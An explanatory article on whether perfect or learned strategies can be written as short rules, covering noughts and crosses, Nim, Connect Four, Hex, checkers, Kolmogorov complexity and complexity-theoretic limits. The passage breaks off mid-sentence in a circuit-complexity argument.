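# Whether learned strategies can be written as short rules, and how the complexity of the task limits this

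## What does it mean to write a strategy as short rules?

In game theory, a strategy specifies what a player does in every situation that can arise. Similarly, in a task that is not a game, such as naming the object in a photograph, a strategy specifies an answer for every possible input. People have written perfect strategies for some games in a single sentence, but for others the only perfect strategy anyone has is a huge database. Neural networks now play games and recognise images well, although nobody has short rules for what they do. Whether such rules exist for a task depends partly on the task and partly on what counts as a short rule.

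### Eight rules for noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is the easy case. Two players take turns to mark the squares of a three-by-three grid, X first, and three marks in a row win. If neither player errs, the game is a draw. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, usually get the credit for a list of eight rules, from a program of 1972, that never loses. The player goes down the list and follows the first rule that applies:

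1. Win: complete a row of three.
2. Block: if the opponent has two in a row and the third square is empty, take it.
3. Fork: make two separate threats to win at once.
4. Block a fork: if the opponent could fork next turn, prevent it. If there are several forks to prevent, make two in a row so that the opponent has to defend, provided that the defence does not itself create a fork.
5. Take the centre.
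6. Take the corner opposite one that the opponent holds.
7. Take any empty corner.
8. Take any empty side square.

An ordered set of "if this holds, do that" statements, read in this way, is a rule list, and what the strategy does depends heavily on the order. Suppose the squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row. X opens in corner 1, O takes the centre, and X takes the opposite corner, 9. O has nothing to complete, nothing to block and no fork to make, but X could fork at 3 or 7, so rule 4, "block a fork", applies. If O takes corner 3, making two in a row with the centre, X has to answer at 7, which threatens to win at both 4 and 8, and O loses. If O takes side square 2 instead, X has to answer at 8, which creates only one threat. O blocks it, and the game ends in a draw. The same eight rules would lose this game if "take any empty corner" came above "block a fork".

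Description length is the number of symbols or bits needed to write something down in a stated language, so the length of this list depends on the language used. "Fork" is one word for a player who knows the term, but a player who does not needs a sentence. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) describes the same eight rules in a much poorer language, that of a small neural network whose parameters all come from the rules rather than from examples. Each rule had to become a condition that the network could check in one pass over the board. In that form the rules fell short in 80 of the 4,520 unfinished positions (1.8 per cent). The network stores those 80 as individual exceptions, and has a total of 15,781 parameters. Rule 4 is a likely source of these failures, since its proviso depends on the opponent's next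 move. Garrido Merchán calls the exceptions left over the residual description length, and treats it as an upper bound because a better set of rules might leave fewer.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, is a measure of description length that depends much less on the language. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) writes it as K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where U is a general-purpose computer, p is a program and |p| is the program's length. Changing the computer or programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, which depends on the two languages and not on x. This constant may outweigh everything else for an object as small as a strategy for noughts and crosses, but it hardly matters for a very large object. The definition sets no limit on how long the program may run, so shortness alone is far too easy a test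 of whether a strategy can be written as short rules.

### A short program that may never finish

In a finite game for two players, with no element of chance and with everything in view of both, each position has a definite value: one side can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Ernst Zermelo proved this in 1913. Minimax is the procedure that computes the value, by search, which means working through possible continuations instead of reading the move off the position. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, writes it as a recursion:

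V(p) = the final result, if the game is over at p; otherwise the largest value of −V(p·m) over all legal moves m.

Here p·m is the position after move m. V is always the value for the player to move, so the minus sign converts the opponent's gain into one's own loss. The best move is the one that gives the maximum.

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) illustrates minimax with a small tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Each of the nine resulting positions has a score from White's point of view. Black will pick the lowest score in each group. These minima are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move and can count on +1. The scores come from an evaluation function, a formula that rates a position without searching further, because a chess search has to stop before the game ends. In noughts and crosses the search can run to the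 end. In the game above, O had six empty squares to choose from, which could be filled in at most 720 orders. Minimax gives −1 for either corner and 0 for any side square, so it finds the right move, a side square, without using the concept of a fork.

The rules of a game plus the recursion make a short program that plays perfectly, but for chess it would take far too long to run. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per position, hence roughly 10³ possibilities for a move and its reply, and a game of 40 moves, which gives 10¹²⁰ variations. He wrote that at one variation per microsecond, the first move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years (his figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶). At the opposite extreme is what he called a dictionary, which lists the correct move for each of some 10⁴³ positions. A player with the dictionary could answer at once, but nobody could build it. Such dictionaries do exist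 for chess positions with only a few pieces left, and are called endgame tables or tablebases.

*Compressed Game Solving* (Considine, 2024) describes a general trade-off between storage and time. For an ending that lasts p plies (a ply is one player's turn), minimax needs storage proportional to log p and time that grows exponentially with p. A full table of n positions needs storage proportional to n, but lookups take constant time. The dictionary of perfect chess still has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a few pages of code could print it, given enough time.

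People who solve games for a living have had to guard their definitions against this trick. They distinguish three levels:

- An ultra-weak solution establishes only the value of the starting position. Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, is a proven win for the first player by an argument that supplies no winning moves.
- A weak solution adds a method by which a player secures that value from the start against any opponent.
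- A strong solution gives perfect play from every legal position.

*Graph Ramsey games* adds the condition "assuming reasonable computing resources" to the weak and strong levels. Without this condition, minimax would count as a strong solution of chess.

A weak solution can be shorter than a strong one because a player needs no rules for positions that their strategy never reaches. *Move first, and become unbeatable* (Pan, 2022) gives an example from the misère version of noughts and crosses, where three in a row loses. The first player can always draw by taking the centre and then playing the square opposite the opponent's last mark. The first player never completes a line through the centre, because the opponent holds one end of it, and could complete any other line only after the opponent had completed the one opposite. The whole strategy fits in one sentence, but it doesn't cover boards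 on which the first player opened in a corner. The saving is much greater in larger games. Othello has about 10²⁸ positions by Considine's table, and the weak solution announced in *Othello is Solved* (2023) required solving about 1.5 billion of them. Takizawa proposes an intermediate level, "semi-strong", which covers every position that can arise as long as at least one player makes no mistakes. For Connect Four, the semi-strong solution was 9,074 times smaller than a published strong solution.

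### Why a network's weights are not a rule list

A neural network is a long formula. For a board game, its input is a row of ones and zeros that encode which mark is on which square. The first layer multiplies these by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products and, in the most common design, replaces any negative sum with zero. The next layer does the same with the results, and the last one produces a score for each move. If someone sets the weights by hand, the rule is visible in the arithmetic. For example, the formula can check whether X can win on square 3 along the top row by adding three indicators (X on 1, X on 2, 3 empty) and subtracting 2. The result is 1 if all three conditions hold, and otherwise zero or less, which the formula turns into zero. In training, a program usually starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over many examples or games,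 in whatever direction reduces the error. Nothing in this process confines a condition to a single sum, and nothing records what each weight is for.

Such a network encodes a strategy in the strict sense, since its weights determine a move in every position. But you have to run the network to find out the move, and Garrido Merchán calls its behaviour on an untried input an empirical question. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the network computes by studying its weights and activations (the intermediate values the network produces).

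### Four tests

A set of rules worth having must therefore pass more than one test. It should be short, quick to carry out, readable by a person, and accurate to a stated degree. Familiar ways of choosing a move fail in different places:

| Way of choosing a move | Short | Quick | Readable | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: number the legal moves, play the first | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Chess: minimax to the end of the game | yes | no | yes | perfect |
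| Chess: dictionary of all positions | no | yes | one entry at a time | perfect |
| Chess: trained network without search | no | yes | no | only by measurement |
| Chess: players' maxims | yes | yes | yes | often right |
| Noughts and crosses: the eight rules | yes | yes | yes | perfect |

The length of a rule list has to include its exceptions, so eight rules with half a million special cases are a long list.

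What counts as "quick" depends on who is playing. A computer can search noughts and crosses to the end instantly, but Pan considers minimax impractical for a human player even in this game and gives people a simpler procedure to follow.

Readability is the vaguest of the four, and no formula measures it. A reader should be able to follow the rules and apply them without a machine, so the rules should usually be written in terms a person can recognise on the board, like "fork" or "opposite corner". Short rules can still be unreadable. The shortest program for a strategy could be an opaque string of bits, since the definition of Kolmogorov complexity requires only that the program work.

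Under Garrido Merchán's condition, play is perfect if every chosen move leaves the value of the position unchanged for the player who moves. For imperfect play, accuracy has to be given as a number, with a statement of what it counts. The hand-set rules for noughts and crosses, without their stored exceptions, were adequate in 98.2 per cent of positions, but they could still lose repeatedly to an opponent who knew how to reach one of the other 80 positions. Most human advice about games is less exact. Shannon's examples are that a queen, rook, bishop, knight and pawn are worth about 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1, and that rooks belong on open files. These are heuristics, rules that are often right but not guaranteed to be, and Shannon thought that one could probably find a counterexample to any principle of chess.

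Accuracy also means something different when the rules are meant to describe an existing player rather than the game. In distillation into rules, people train or write a small decision tree or program to imitate a learned strategy. They can judge the copy by how well it plays or by how closely it agrees with the original. An explanation is faithful if one can recover the system's actual behaviour from it, and completely faithful if this holds for every input, including those where the system blunders. Rules for perfect play would therefore be an unfaithful account of a network that plays imperfectly.

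### Three senses in which a task is complex

A task can be complex because it has many positions, because perfect play takes a lot of computation, or because doing it requires a lot of information about the world. People often confuse these kinds of complexity, but they affect the search for short rules differently.

The number of positions is the easiest measure of a game's complexity, but it is a poor guide to how well short rules will work. Garrido Merchán's tests include Dots and Boxes on a two-by-two grid, where players draw edges and claim the boxes they complete. It has 4,095 unfinished positions, slightly fewer than noughts and crosses, yet the rules devised for it left 556 exceptions, compared with 80 for noughts and crosses. This is because a player can sometimes get more boxes later by leaving one they could take now. "Complete a box when you can" therefore fails as a first rule,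 while "complete a row" always works in noughts and crosses.

Minimax can't play chess perfectly in practice because it would need too much computation. The rules of chess alone determine the right move in every position, but there isn't enough time to work it out. Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the computation they require grows with the size of the problem, so that is where one would look for proof that no shortcut exists.

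Some tasks also require information about the world, which is a different kind of obstacle. You can't calculate the Hungarian word for bread from a short starting point, or work out that way how a lynx differs from a large house cat in a photograph. A rule list that covers such a task has to contain the facts in some form.

Trained networks blur this last distinction, as Finzi and colleagues show with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without human games. It started with only the rules and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe, and ended up with a large set of weights that play at a superhuman level. By Kolmogorov's measure, those weights contain almost no information beyond the short recipe that generated them. Finzi and colleagues object that an observer with limited time cannot rerun the recipe, so the structure in the weights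 is new information to that observer. They propose a measure, epiplexity, for the amount of structure that a computationally limited observer can extract from data. On this view, you cannot tell from a network's size which kind of complexity it has absorbed. Its weights may hold facts that no rule could have generated, or the stored results of a long calculation. A short exact description is certain to exist only in the second case, and it might take too long for anyone to run.

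## Which games have short perfect strategies?

Some games have known rules for perfect play that are both short and quick to carry out. One is Nim, whose rule stays the same length however many positions the game has.

### Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from several heaps. On each turn, a player takes one or more objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. Charles Bouton, a Harvard mathematician, published a complete solution in 1901. His rule uses the size of each heap in binary. For each binary place (ones, twos, fours and so on), the player counts the heaps that have a 1 there and writes 0 if the count is even or 1 if it is odd. These digits form the binary sum of the heaps, and the player should always leave the opponent a sum of zero.

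For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the sum comes out as follows:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In Nim, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 have a nim-sum of 2, or 010 in binary. Only the twos column has an odd number of 1s, and its single 1 comes from the heap of 3. The only winning move is to take two objects from that heap, which leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, with a nim-sum of zero. If the opponent then removes the whole heap of 5, the player reduces the 4 to 1. This leaves two single objects, so the opponent has to take one and the player takes the last.

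The rule works because every move from a sum of zero makes the sum nonzero, while from any other sum the player can always move to zero. Each move changes one heap, and so changes at least one of that heap's binary digits. This turns an even column odd or an odd one even, so a sum of zero becomes nonzero. To get from any other sum to zero, the player finds the leftmost odd column, picks a heap with a 1 in it, and flips that heap's digit in every odd column. The leftmost digit to change goes from 1 to 0, so the heap shrinks, as the rules require. Taking the last object leaves a sum of zero, so an opponent who always faces zero can never take it.

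Nim with ten heaps of up to a million objects each has about 10⁶⁰ positions, far more than the 10⁴³ that Shannon estimated for chess. A player can still find the right move in a few minutes with pencil and paper by lining up the ten heap sizes in binary, each at most 20 digits long. The rule is a strong solution because it covers every position, but neural networks trained on Nim have often failed to learn it.

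The rule is only slightly longer for the version of Nim in which whoever takes the last object loses. The player follows Bouton's rule until their move would leave no heap with more than one object, and then leaves an odd number of heaps of one object. In the example above, with heaps of 1 and 4, the player would take all 4, and the opponent would have to take the last object.

### Connect Four, played to lose

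Connect Four is played on an upright grid with seven columns and six rows. Two players take turns dropping a disc into a column, where it falls to the lowest free square. The first player to get four discs in a line, horizontally, vertically or diagonally, wins. In misère Connect Four, that player loses. Both versions end at the first line of four, so they have the same 4,531,985,219,092 positions. But *Misère Connect Four is Solved* (Steele and Larremore, 2024) proves that the second player can always win the misère version with the very simple strategy of playing only in even rows.

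The rows are numbered 1 to 6 from the bottom, and X moves first. O's strategy is to play in the column X has just used, which doesn't require counting rows. X's first disc must go in row 1, and O plays directly above it in row 2. Every column now holds an even number of discs, so X's next disc must also land in an odd row. Because the number of rows is even, there is always a free square above X's new disc, and O takes it. This continues until the end of the game, so X gets only odd rows and O only even ones.

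A vertical or diagonal line of four passes through both odd and even rows, so neither player can complete one. Every O has an X directly underneath, so O can't complete a horizontal line before X has completed one in the row below. X can delay completing a line longest by avoiding the middle column, which keeps X's discs in the bottom row in two groups of three. After 36 moves the other six columns are full, so X has to play at the bottom of the middle column, which completes a line and loses the game on the 37th move.

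Steele and Larremore extend this argument to every finite board with an even number of rows, and to lines of any length k that fits into the width w. X loses by move 1 + (w − ⌊w/k⌋)h at the latest, where h is the height and ⌊w/k⌋ (w/k rounded down) is the number of columns that X can leave empty. A board with a thousand rows and a thousand columns would have vastly more positions than the standard one, but the same one-sentence strategy would work on it.

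Adding one row makes the strategy longer. If the number of rows is odd, X can take the top square of a column, and O has no square above it to reply in. Steele and Larremore therefore treat the bottom row separately. If the opponent plays there, the player makes a safe move there too, and otherwise plays on top of the opponent's disc. A safe move is one that does not complete a line in the bottom row, and proving that one always exists was one of the most technical parts of the paper. For lines of three or more, this strategy wins for the second player if the board has an even number of columns and for the first player if it has an odd number.

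All of these are weak solutions. On the standard board, O can win from the start by following the rule, but the rule doesn't cover a position in which O has already replied in another column.

### Ordinary Connect Four

In ordinary Connect Four, O would lose by the seventh disc if it always played on top of X's last disc, because X could take four neighbouring squares in the bottom row. The first player wins with perfect play, but nobody has found a winning strategy short enough to fit on a page. James Allen announced a solution to the game in October 1988, and Victor Allis announced his own 15 days later.

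Allis used nine rules, each with a proof. The best known, claimeven, applies the reply from the misère game to a single pair of squares. When the opponent plays in an odd row, the player takes the even square directly above. The standard board has 69 possible lines of four. If O could apply claimeven in every column, O would get at least one square in 57 of them, so X could never complete those. The other 12 are the horizontal lines in rows 1, 3 and 5. X has to avoid completing these lines in the misère game, but in the ordinary game they would win for X, so O needs other rules to stop them.

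Another of Allis's rules, baseinverse, applies to two squares that are both open to play. If X takes one, O takes the other, so X can't complete any line that needs both. This helps against lines in the bottom row. But if one of those squares is also the lower half of a claimeven pair and X plays there, O needs to reply in two places at once, so the rules can't always be combined. Allis's program, VICTOR, looked for a set of rules that never required two replies to the same move and that together stopped every line the opponent could still make. If it found one, the opponent couldn't win from that position, and VICTOR didn't need to search further.

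On boards with six columns and any even number of rows, these rules are enough to show that the second player can at least draw. On the standard board, Allis also needed search to get from the opening to positions that the rules could settle, although Steele and Larremore describe his solution as a set of rules that guarantees a win for the first player. To play in real time, VICTOR used a database of about half a million positions. Even a proof may be of little help to a human player. Allen had proved that the first player can force a win, yet he wrote that against experienced people he almost always won when moving second but sometimes only drew when moving first.

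A second kind of solution stores the results of some positions and finds the rest by searching. Tromp, in *John's Connect Four Playground*, describes a database of the results of all positions after eight discs, which took about 40,000 hours to compute on 1990s workstations. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Connect-4* (1995) contains 67,557 of these positions, those in which nobody has won yet and the next move isn't forced. In a discussion on Hacker News, Tromp said that his table compresses to only 12 kilobytes. Each result is a win, a draw or a loss, and five of them fit into one byte, since 3⁵ is 243 and a byte has 256 values. He used the remaining 13 values to shorten runs of equal results. The table is in practice a strong solution, because with it a program can find the best move from any position within seconds, by searching later positions to the end of the game and earlier ones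 as far as the eighth disc.

Even the 12 kilobytes are no longer necessary. Tromp reported in the same discussion that his program solves the game from scratch in under two and a half minutes on one core of a typical 2013 processor. It visits about 1.5 billion positions, or roughly one in 3,000 of those that exist. The search program alone is therefore a short description of perfect play for a computer with time to run it, but a person can't use it.

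At the other extreme, Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, stored the result of every position. The program first worked forwards from the empty board to find every position that can arise after each number of discs. It then worked backwards from the full boards, using minimax to mark each position as a win, a draw or a loss. This took 47 hours on a single processor core and produced an 89.6-gigabyte table. A player in a winning position can win by always choosing a move that keeps the position winning, because the board eventually fills up. Böck added a search only to find the fastest win. If both sides play as well as possible, the first player opens in the centre and wins with the 41st disc, leaving one square empty.

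The table takes about a sixth of a bit per position, roughly a tenth of what a plain list of wins, draws and losses would take. Böck achieved this with binary decision diagrams, which are networks of yes-or-no questions about the squares. Different positions share the parts of the network they have in common. Böck needed about 60 million questions to describe which positions can arise in the game, but over 1.1 billion to describe the results for the positions with 27 discs alone. These figures depend on how the board is encoded. With an older encoding, 128 gigabytes of memory were not enough to solve the game.

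WeakC4, a project by a programmer known as 2swap, is an attempt at a solution that people can look at and that needs no search. daily.dev's *WeakC4, or Distilling an Emergent Object* describes two parts. The first is a small tree of opening moves, which needs only one good move for the first player after each reply by the opponent. The second is a set of "steady state diagrams", one for each position where a branch of the tree ends. Each diagram is a board with marks on its squares, and the marks' order of priority determines the first player's next move. The diagrams extend the idea of claimeven. Each is in effect a list of rules for the rest of the game from one position, so the player no longer needs the tree or a search. According to a comment on Hacker News, 2swap found the diagrams with a genetic algorithm, a method that makes random changes to candidates and keeps the better ones.

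WeakC4 is usually said to take up about 150 kilobytes, as many characters as a text of roughly 25,000 words. This figure appears in Random Chaos' *Connect 4 Weakly Solved in 150KB With Zero Runtime Search*, which its publisher labels as an AI-generated summary, so it is less certain than the other sizes. The project includes flash cards for memorising the opening tree, but another commenter complained that it still gives little intuition for how to win. Tromp didn't consider WeakC4 fundamentally different from Allis's solution. He thought 2swap had generalised and streamlined the rules, and had chosen winning moves that keep the tree small.

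Tromp's table is about a twelfth of the reported size of WeakC4 and covers every position, but it can't be used without search. WeakC4 needs no search, but it helps only a first player who has followed it from the start. Böck's table covers every position and needs no search to keep a win, but it is about 600,000 times the size of WeakC4. Considine described this trade-off between storage and time.

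### A proof without a strategy

Hex players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, usually 11 by 11. To win, a player must connect their own two sides of the board with an unbroken chain. When the board is full, exactly one player has such a chain, so there are no draws. John Nash proved that the first player can win, using an argument called strategy stealing.

Suppose the second player in Hex had a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if moving second. If the strategy called for a stone in the cell the extra stone already occupied, the first player would place another stone anywhere. An extra stone never hurts its owner in Hex, so the first player would win. But both players can't win, so the second player has no winning strategy. Since Hex has no draws, the first player must have one.

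The argument holds for boards of every size, but it doesn't show where to place even the first stone. *Quixo Is Solved* (2020) reports that researchers had solved boards up to 10 by 10, but had no winning strategy for the original 11 by 11 board. Strategy stealing also doesn't work for Connect Four, where an extra disc can hurt its owner by changing who will have to play under an important square.

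Hex is easier to play perfectly on an 11 by 12 board than on an 11 by 11 board, even though the larger board has more positions. On the 11 by 12 board, the player with the shorter distance to cover can win by following a one-sentence rule, even when moving second. Each cell is paired with a cell in the other half of the board, and whenever the opponent takes a cell, the player takes the other cell in the pair.

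### Solutions that only machines can use

Checkers, the American and British form of draughts, has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that it is a draw with perfect play. According to Steele and Larremore, the solution required three programs that searched forwards from the starting position and a database of results for every position with ten pieces or fewer. The forward search could stop when it reached a position in the database. Othello, in which players turn over each other's discs by trapping them between their own, is also a draw with perfect play, according to *Othello is Solved*. That solution relies on the results of the roughly 1.5 billion positions mentioned above.

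Both are weak solutions, and nobody has published a set of rules that would replace either. According to Steele and Larremore, a person can play noughts and crosses perfectly against anyone and can understand perfect Connect Four play against a perfect opponent, but only machines play perfect checkers.

Checkers may have a short strategy even though its known solution is very large, because a computation can establish who wins a game without revealing whether there is a simple reason. Misère Connect Four has as many positions as the ordinary game, and a program like Böck's could have solved it in the same way. The result would have been another large table, and someone looking up positions in it might never have noticed that O can always win by playing in the column X has just used.

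Reversing the goal doesn't always make a game easier, either. Steele and Larremore point out that ordinary checkers has a weak solution while its misère version has none. Ordinary chess is unsolved, but its misère version is a win for the first player. They also cite a proof that games exist with every combination of ordinary and misère winners, so the winner of a game doesn't in general determine the winner of its misère version.

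### What the short strategies have in common

In each of the short strategies, the player maintains a simple property of the position, which the opponent has to break and the player can always restore. In Nim, the property is a binary sum of zero. In misère Connect Four, every column holds an even number of discs. In misère noughts and crosses, the player holds the centre, and each of the opponent's marks lies opposite one of the player's own. The player can check the property at a glance or with a little arithmetic, and does not need to look ahead because a proof covers all the possible continuations.

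The easiest way to keep such a property is to pair up the squares and answer each move in the paired square. This works only if the paired square is always free. In misère Connect Four, an even number of rows guarantees a free square above each of X's discs. With an odd number, the pairs don't fill the board, and the strategy needs another rule for the bottom row. In ordinary Connect Four, pairing is still useful, but the pairs overlap and don't block every line.

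Nim also benefits from decomposition, because a move in one heap doesn't change the possible moves in the others. The player therefore needs to know only one number per heap. In the 1930s, Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy independently extended this to all finite games in which both players have the same moves available and whoever can't move loses. They gave each position the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that doesn't belong to any position reachable in one move. The number for a position made of independent parts is the binary sum, without carrying, of the parts' numbers, and the player to move loses exactly when that sum is zero.

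For example, if players may take only one, two or three objects from a heap, the numbers for heaps of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 objects are 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1. Each number is the remainder when the size of the heap is divided by 4, so the whole strategy still fits in a sentence or two. Heaps of 5, 6 and 9 have the numbers 1, 2 and 1, with a binary sum of 2. Taking two objects from the heap of 6 changes its number to 0 and makes the sum zero.

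Decomposition doesn't guarantee a short strategy, however, because the numbers may have no simple pattern. In Grundy's game, a move splits one heap into two unequal heaps, and a player who can't do this loses. Computers have calculated the numbers for billions of heap sizes without finding a repeating pattern, but nobody has proved that there isn't one. A player can still combine the heaps' numbers with a binary sum, but has to calculate or look up each number.

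In Connect Four, horizontal and diagonal lines link the seven columns, so players can't always treat each column as a separate game. In the misère game, O's strategy makes most of these links harmless. In the ordinary game, a move in one column can create a threat in another. Players also alternate turns across the whole board, so once the other columns are full, a player may have to make a bad move in the last one.

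The table below gives the smallest known descriptions for these games, with three versions for ordinary Connect Four. Their sizes are upper limits, because someone may find a shorter description.

| Game | Positions | Type of solution | Shortest known description | Search needed in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misère noughts and crosses | 4,520 unfinished | weak | one sentence | no |
| Nim | unlimited | strong | one sentence | no |
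| Misère Connect Four | 4.5 × 10¹² | weak | one sentence | no |
| Connect Four (WeakC4) | 4.5 × 10¹² | weak | reportedly about 150 KB | no |
| Connect Four (Tromp) | 4.5 × 10¹² | strong | a search program, with an optional 12 KB table | yes |
| Connect Four (Böck) | 4.5 × 10¹² | strong | 89.6 GB table | only for the fastest win |
| Hex, 11 by 11 | fewer than 10⁵⁸ | ultra-weak | no practical strategy as of 2020 | – |
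| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | weak | search results and a database with trillions of entries | yes |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | weak | results for about 1.5 billion positions | yes |

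## What can be proved about the absence of short rules?

Proving that a task has no short rules requires excluding every possible short set of rules, including those nobody has thought of. A simple counting argument shows that most tasks have no short rules, because there are far more tasks than short sets of rules, but it doesn't identify which tasks these are. Proofs about particular games hold only under conditions that matter a great deal in practice.

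### Counting tasks and descriptions

A task whose input is n bits and whose answer is yes or no has 2ⁿ possible inputs. A strategy gives an answer for each input, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) strategies. But only 2ᵏ − 1 strings are shorter than k bits (one of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on). In any description language, each string describes at most one strategy. So if k is well below 2ⁿ, most strategies have no description shorter than k bits.

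With n = 20 there are 1,048,576 inputs and 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ strategies. Listing a strategy's answers describes it in 1,048,576 bits. Fewer than one strategy in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than this list. A page of text is about 24,000 bits, and fewer than one strategy in 2¹⁰²⁴⁵⁷⁶ fits on a page.

Allowing rules to make some mistakes doesn't help much. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) shows that any one fixed set of rules has a probability of at most e^(−2ⁿ/8) of agreeing with a randomly chosen strategy on at least three quarters of the 2ⁿ inputs, so even a very large number of candidate rule sets will probably all fail. For n = 20, this argument covers descriptions of up to about 189,000 bits, or 24 kilobytes. Rao claims the result for descriptions almost as long as the full list, which can't be right. A description could list the correct answers for the first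 60 per cent of inputs and answer "yes" to the rest. It would be much shorter than the full list, and for a typical random strategy it would be wrong on only about 20 per cent of inputs.

The counting argument's weakness is that people don't pick their tasks at random. Perfect chess is one of the rare tasks with a short program, minimax, though it is far too slow to be practical. For any other particular task, the argument doesn't settle whether a short program exists.

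### Why a failed search proves nothing

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every strategy, so we can't always settle a particular case that way. Suppose there were such a program, 10,000 bits long. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, calculate the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity is over a million bits. This second program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program can't exist.

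Trying all the shorter programs doesn't work either, because some of them never stop, and there is no general way to tell which. So although finding a short program proves that the complexity is low, failing to find one after years of searching doesn't prove that it is high.

Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that for any formal system of mathematics there is a constant L such that the system contains no proof that any specific string has a complexity above L. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand on typical machines, far below the terabytes of information they attribute to the largest AI models. Nearly all strings as long as a network's weights have a complexity above L, but nobody can prove this about a particular network's weights.

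We can prove that no short rule exists if the language for writing rules is limited enough. For example, the rule "check whether an odd number of the 20 input bits are 1s" is short in English. But a decision tree that checks one bit at a time has to check all 20 on every path, because changing any unchecked bit would change the answer. The tree therefore needs 1,048,576 leaves, one for each input. Bouton's rule for Nim similarly depends on whether each column of binary digits has an odd number of 1s, so it is short only in a language that has a word for "odd" or some way of counting.

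### Games on growing boards

Complexity theorists can prove much more about the time that perfect play takes. They study a game on boards of every size and ask how the time needed to tell who wins from a given position grows with the side of the board, n. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For example, if it grows as n³, doubling the side multiplies the time by eight. If the time is exponential, such as 2ⁿ, doubling the side squares it.

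The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. EXPTIME contains those that a program can solve in exponential time, where the exponent may be a polynomial in n. Each class includes the one before it.

A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. Stockmeyer and Chandra proved that every problem in EXPTIME has a reduction to a game in which two players take turns changing the true-or-false values of variables, and a logical formula determines who has won. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein then translated a game of this kind into generalized chess, played on an n by n board with one king on each side and more of the other pieces as the board grows. The positions of certain pieces record the values of the variables,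 and White can win the chess position exactly when the corresponding player can win the original game. A fast method for generalized chess would therefore give a fast method for every problem in EXPTIME.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class can be reduced to it. In 1981, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein published a proof that chess is EXPTIME-complete. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983 and for checkers in 1984. His proof for Go assumes the basic ko rule, which forbids immediately recapturing a stone if that would restore the previous position. It doesn't cover rule sets that forbid repeating any earlier position.

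Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that Hex is PSPACE-complete. Hex is easier in this sense than the generalised versions of chess, checkers and Go, in which a game can go on for exponentially many moves. Every move in Hex fills a cell, so a game on an n×n board lasts at most n² moves, and minimax can examine one line of play at a time and reuse the memory for the next.

Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that some problems in EXPTIME are not in P. It follows that no single program can tell in polynomial time who wins at chess on every board size. This result doesn't depend on unproved assumptions. For Hex, the same conclusion holds only if P and PSPACE are different, an unproved claim that nearly everyone believes.

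Rules that name the best move but not the winner need a separate argument. If perfect rules of this kind were fast, one could find the winner by letting them play both sides. This might take exponentially many moves but would need little memory, so chess would be in PSPACE and EXPTIME would equal PSPACE. Researchers consider this equality unlikely but haven't ruled it out.

These results all concern arbitrary positions, so a game can be hard in this sense and still have a very simple weak solution. On an n by n + 1 Hex board, the player with the shorter distance to cover can win from the start by following the pairing rule, however large n is. Hex is hard in this sense because the problem includes positions that a player following the pairing rule would never reach.

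### A separate set of rules for each board

People who play on the standard board don't need rules that work on every other size. Each board size might have its own short, fast set of rules, with no pattern common to all of them. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton considered this possibility for SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. The lecture slides *Circuit complexity* quote their suggestion that there might be "a very short program" for each input size even if no fast program works for all sizes. For example, there might be an efficient chip for formulas with 100,000 variables.

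The usual model for proving that no short rule exists is a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of inputs. Every yes-or-no function of n bits has a circuit, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, so the question is how many gates it needs. A family of circuits has polynomial size if the number of gates grows at most as a fixed power of n.

In their 1980 paper, Karp and Lipton credit Albert Meyer with the theorem that if polynomial-size circuits could solve every problem in EXPTIME, then EXPTIME would collapse to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. That level consists of questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, a certain quick check succeeds?", where x and y have polynomial length. Higher levels have more alternations of "there is" and "for every".

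Generalised chess illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose that polynomial-size circuits could tell who wins. Because generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, such circuits could also tell whether White can force a win from position p within m moves, counting both players' moves. A proposed circuit for this question can be checked for consistency. If it is White's turn, the answer for p and m should be yes exactly when at least one move leads to a position with a yes for m − 1. If it is Black's turn, the answer should be yes exactly when every move leads to such a position. A circuit that passes this check for every position and every m, and is right about finished games, must always be right. So "White can force a win from this position" would be equivalent to "there is a polynomial-size circuit such that, for every position and every m, its answers are consistent, and its answer for this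 position is yes".

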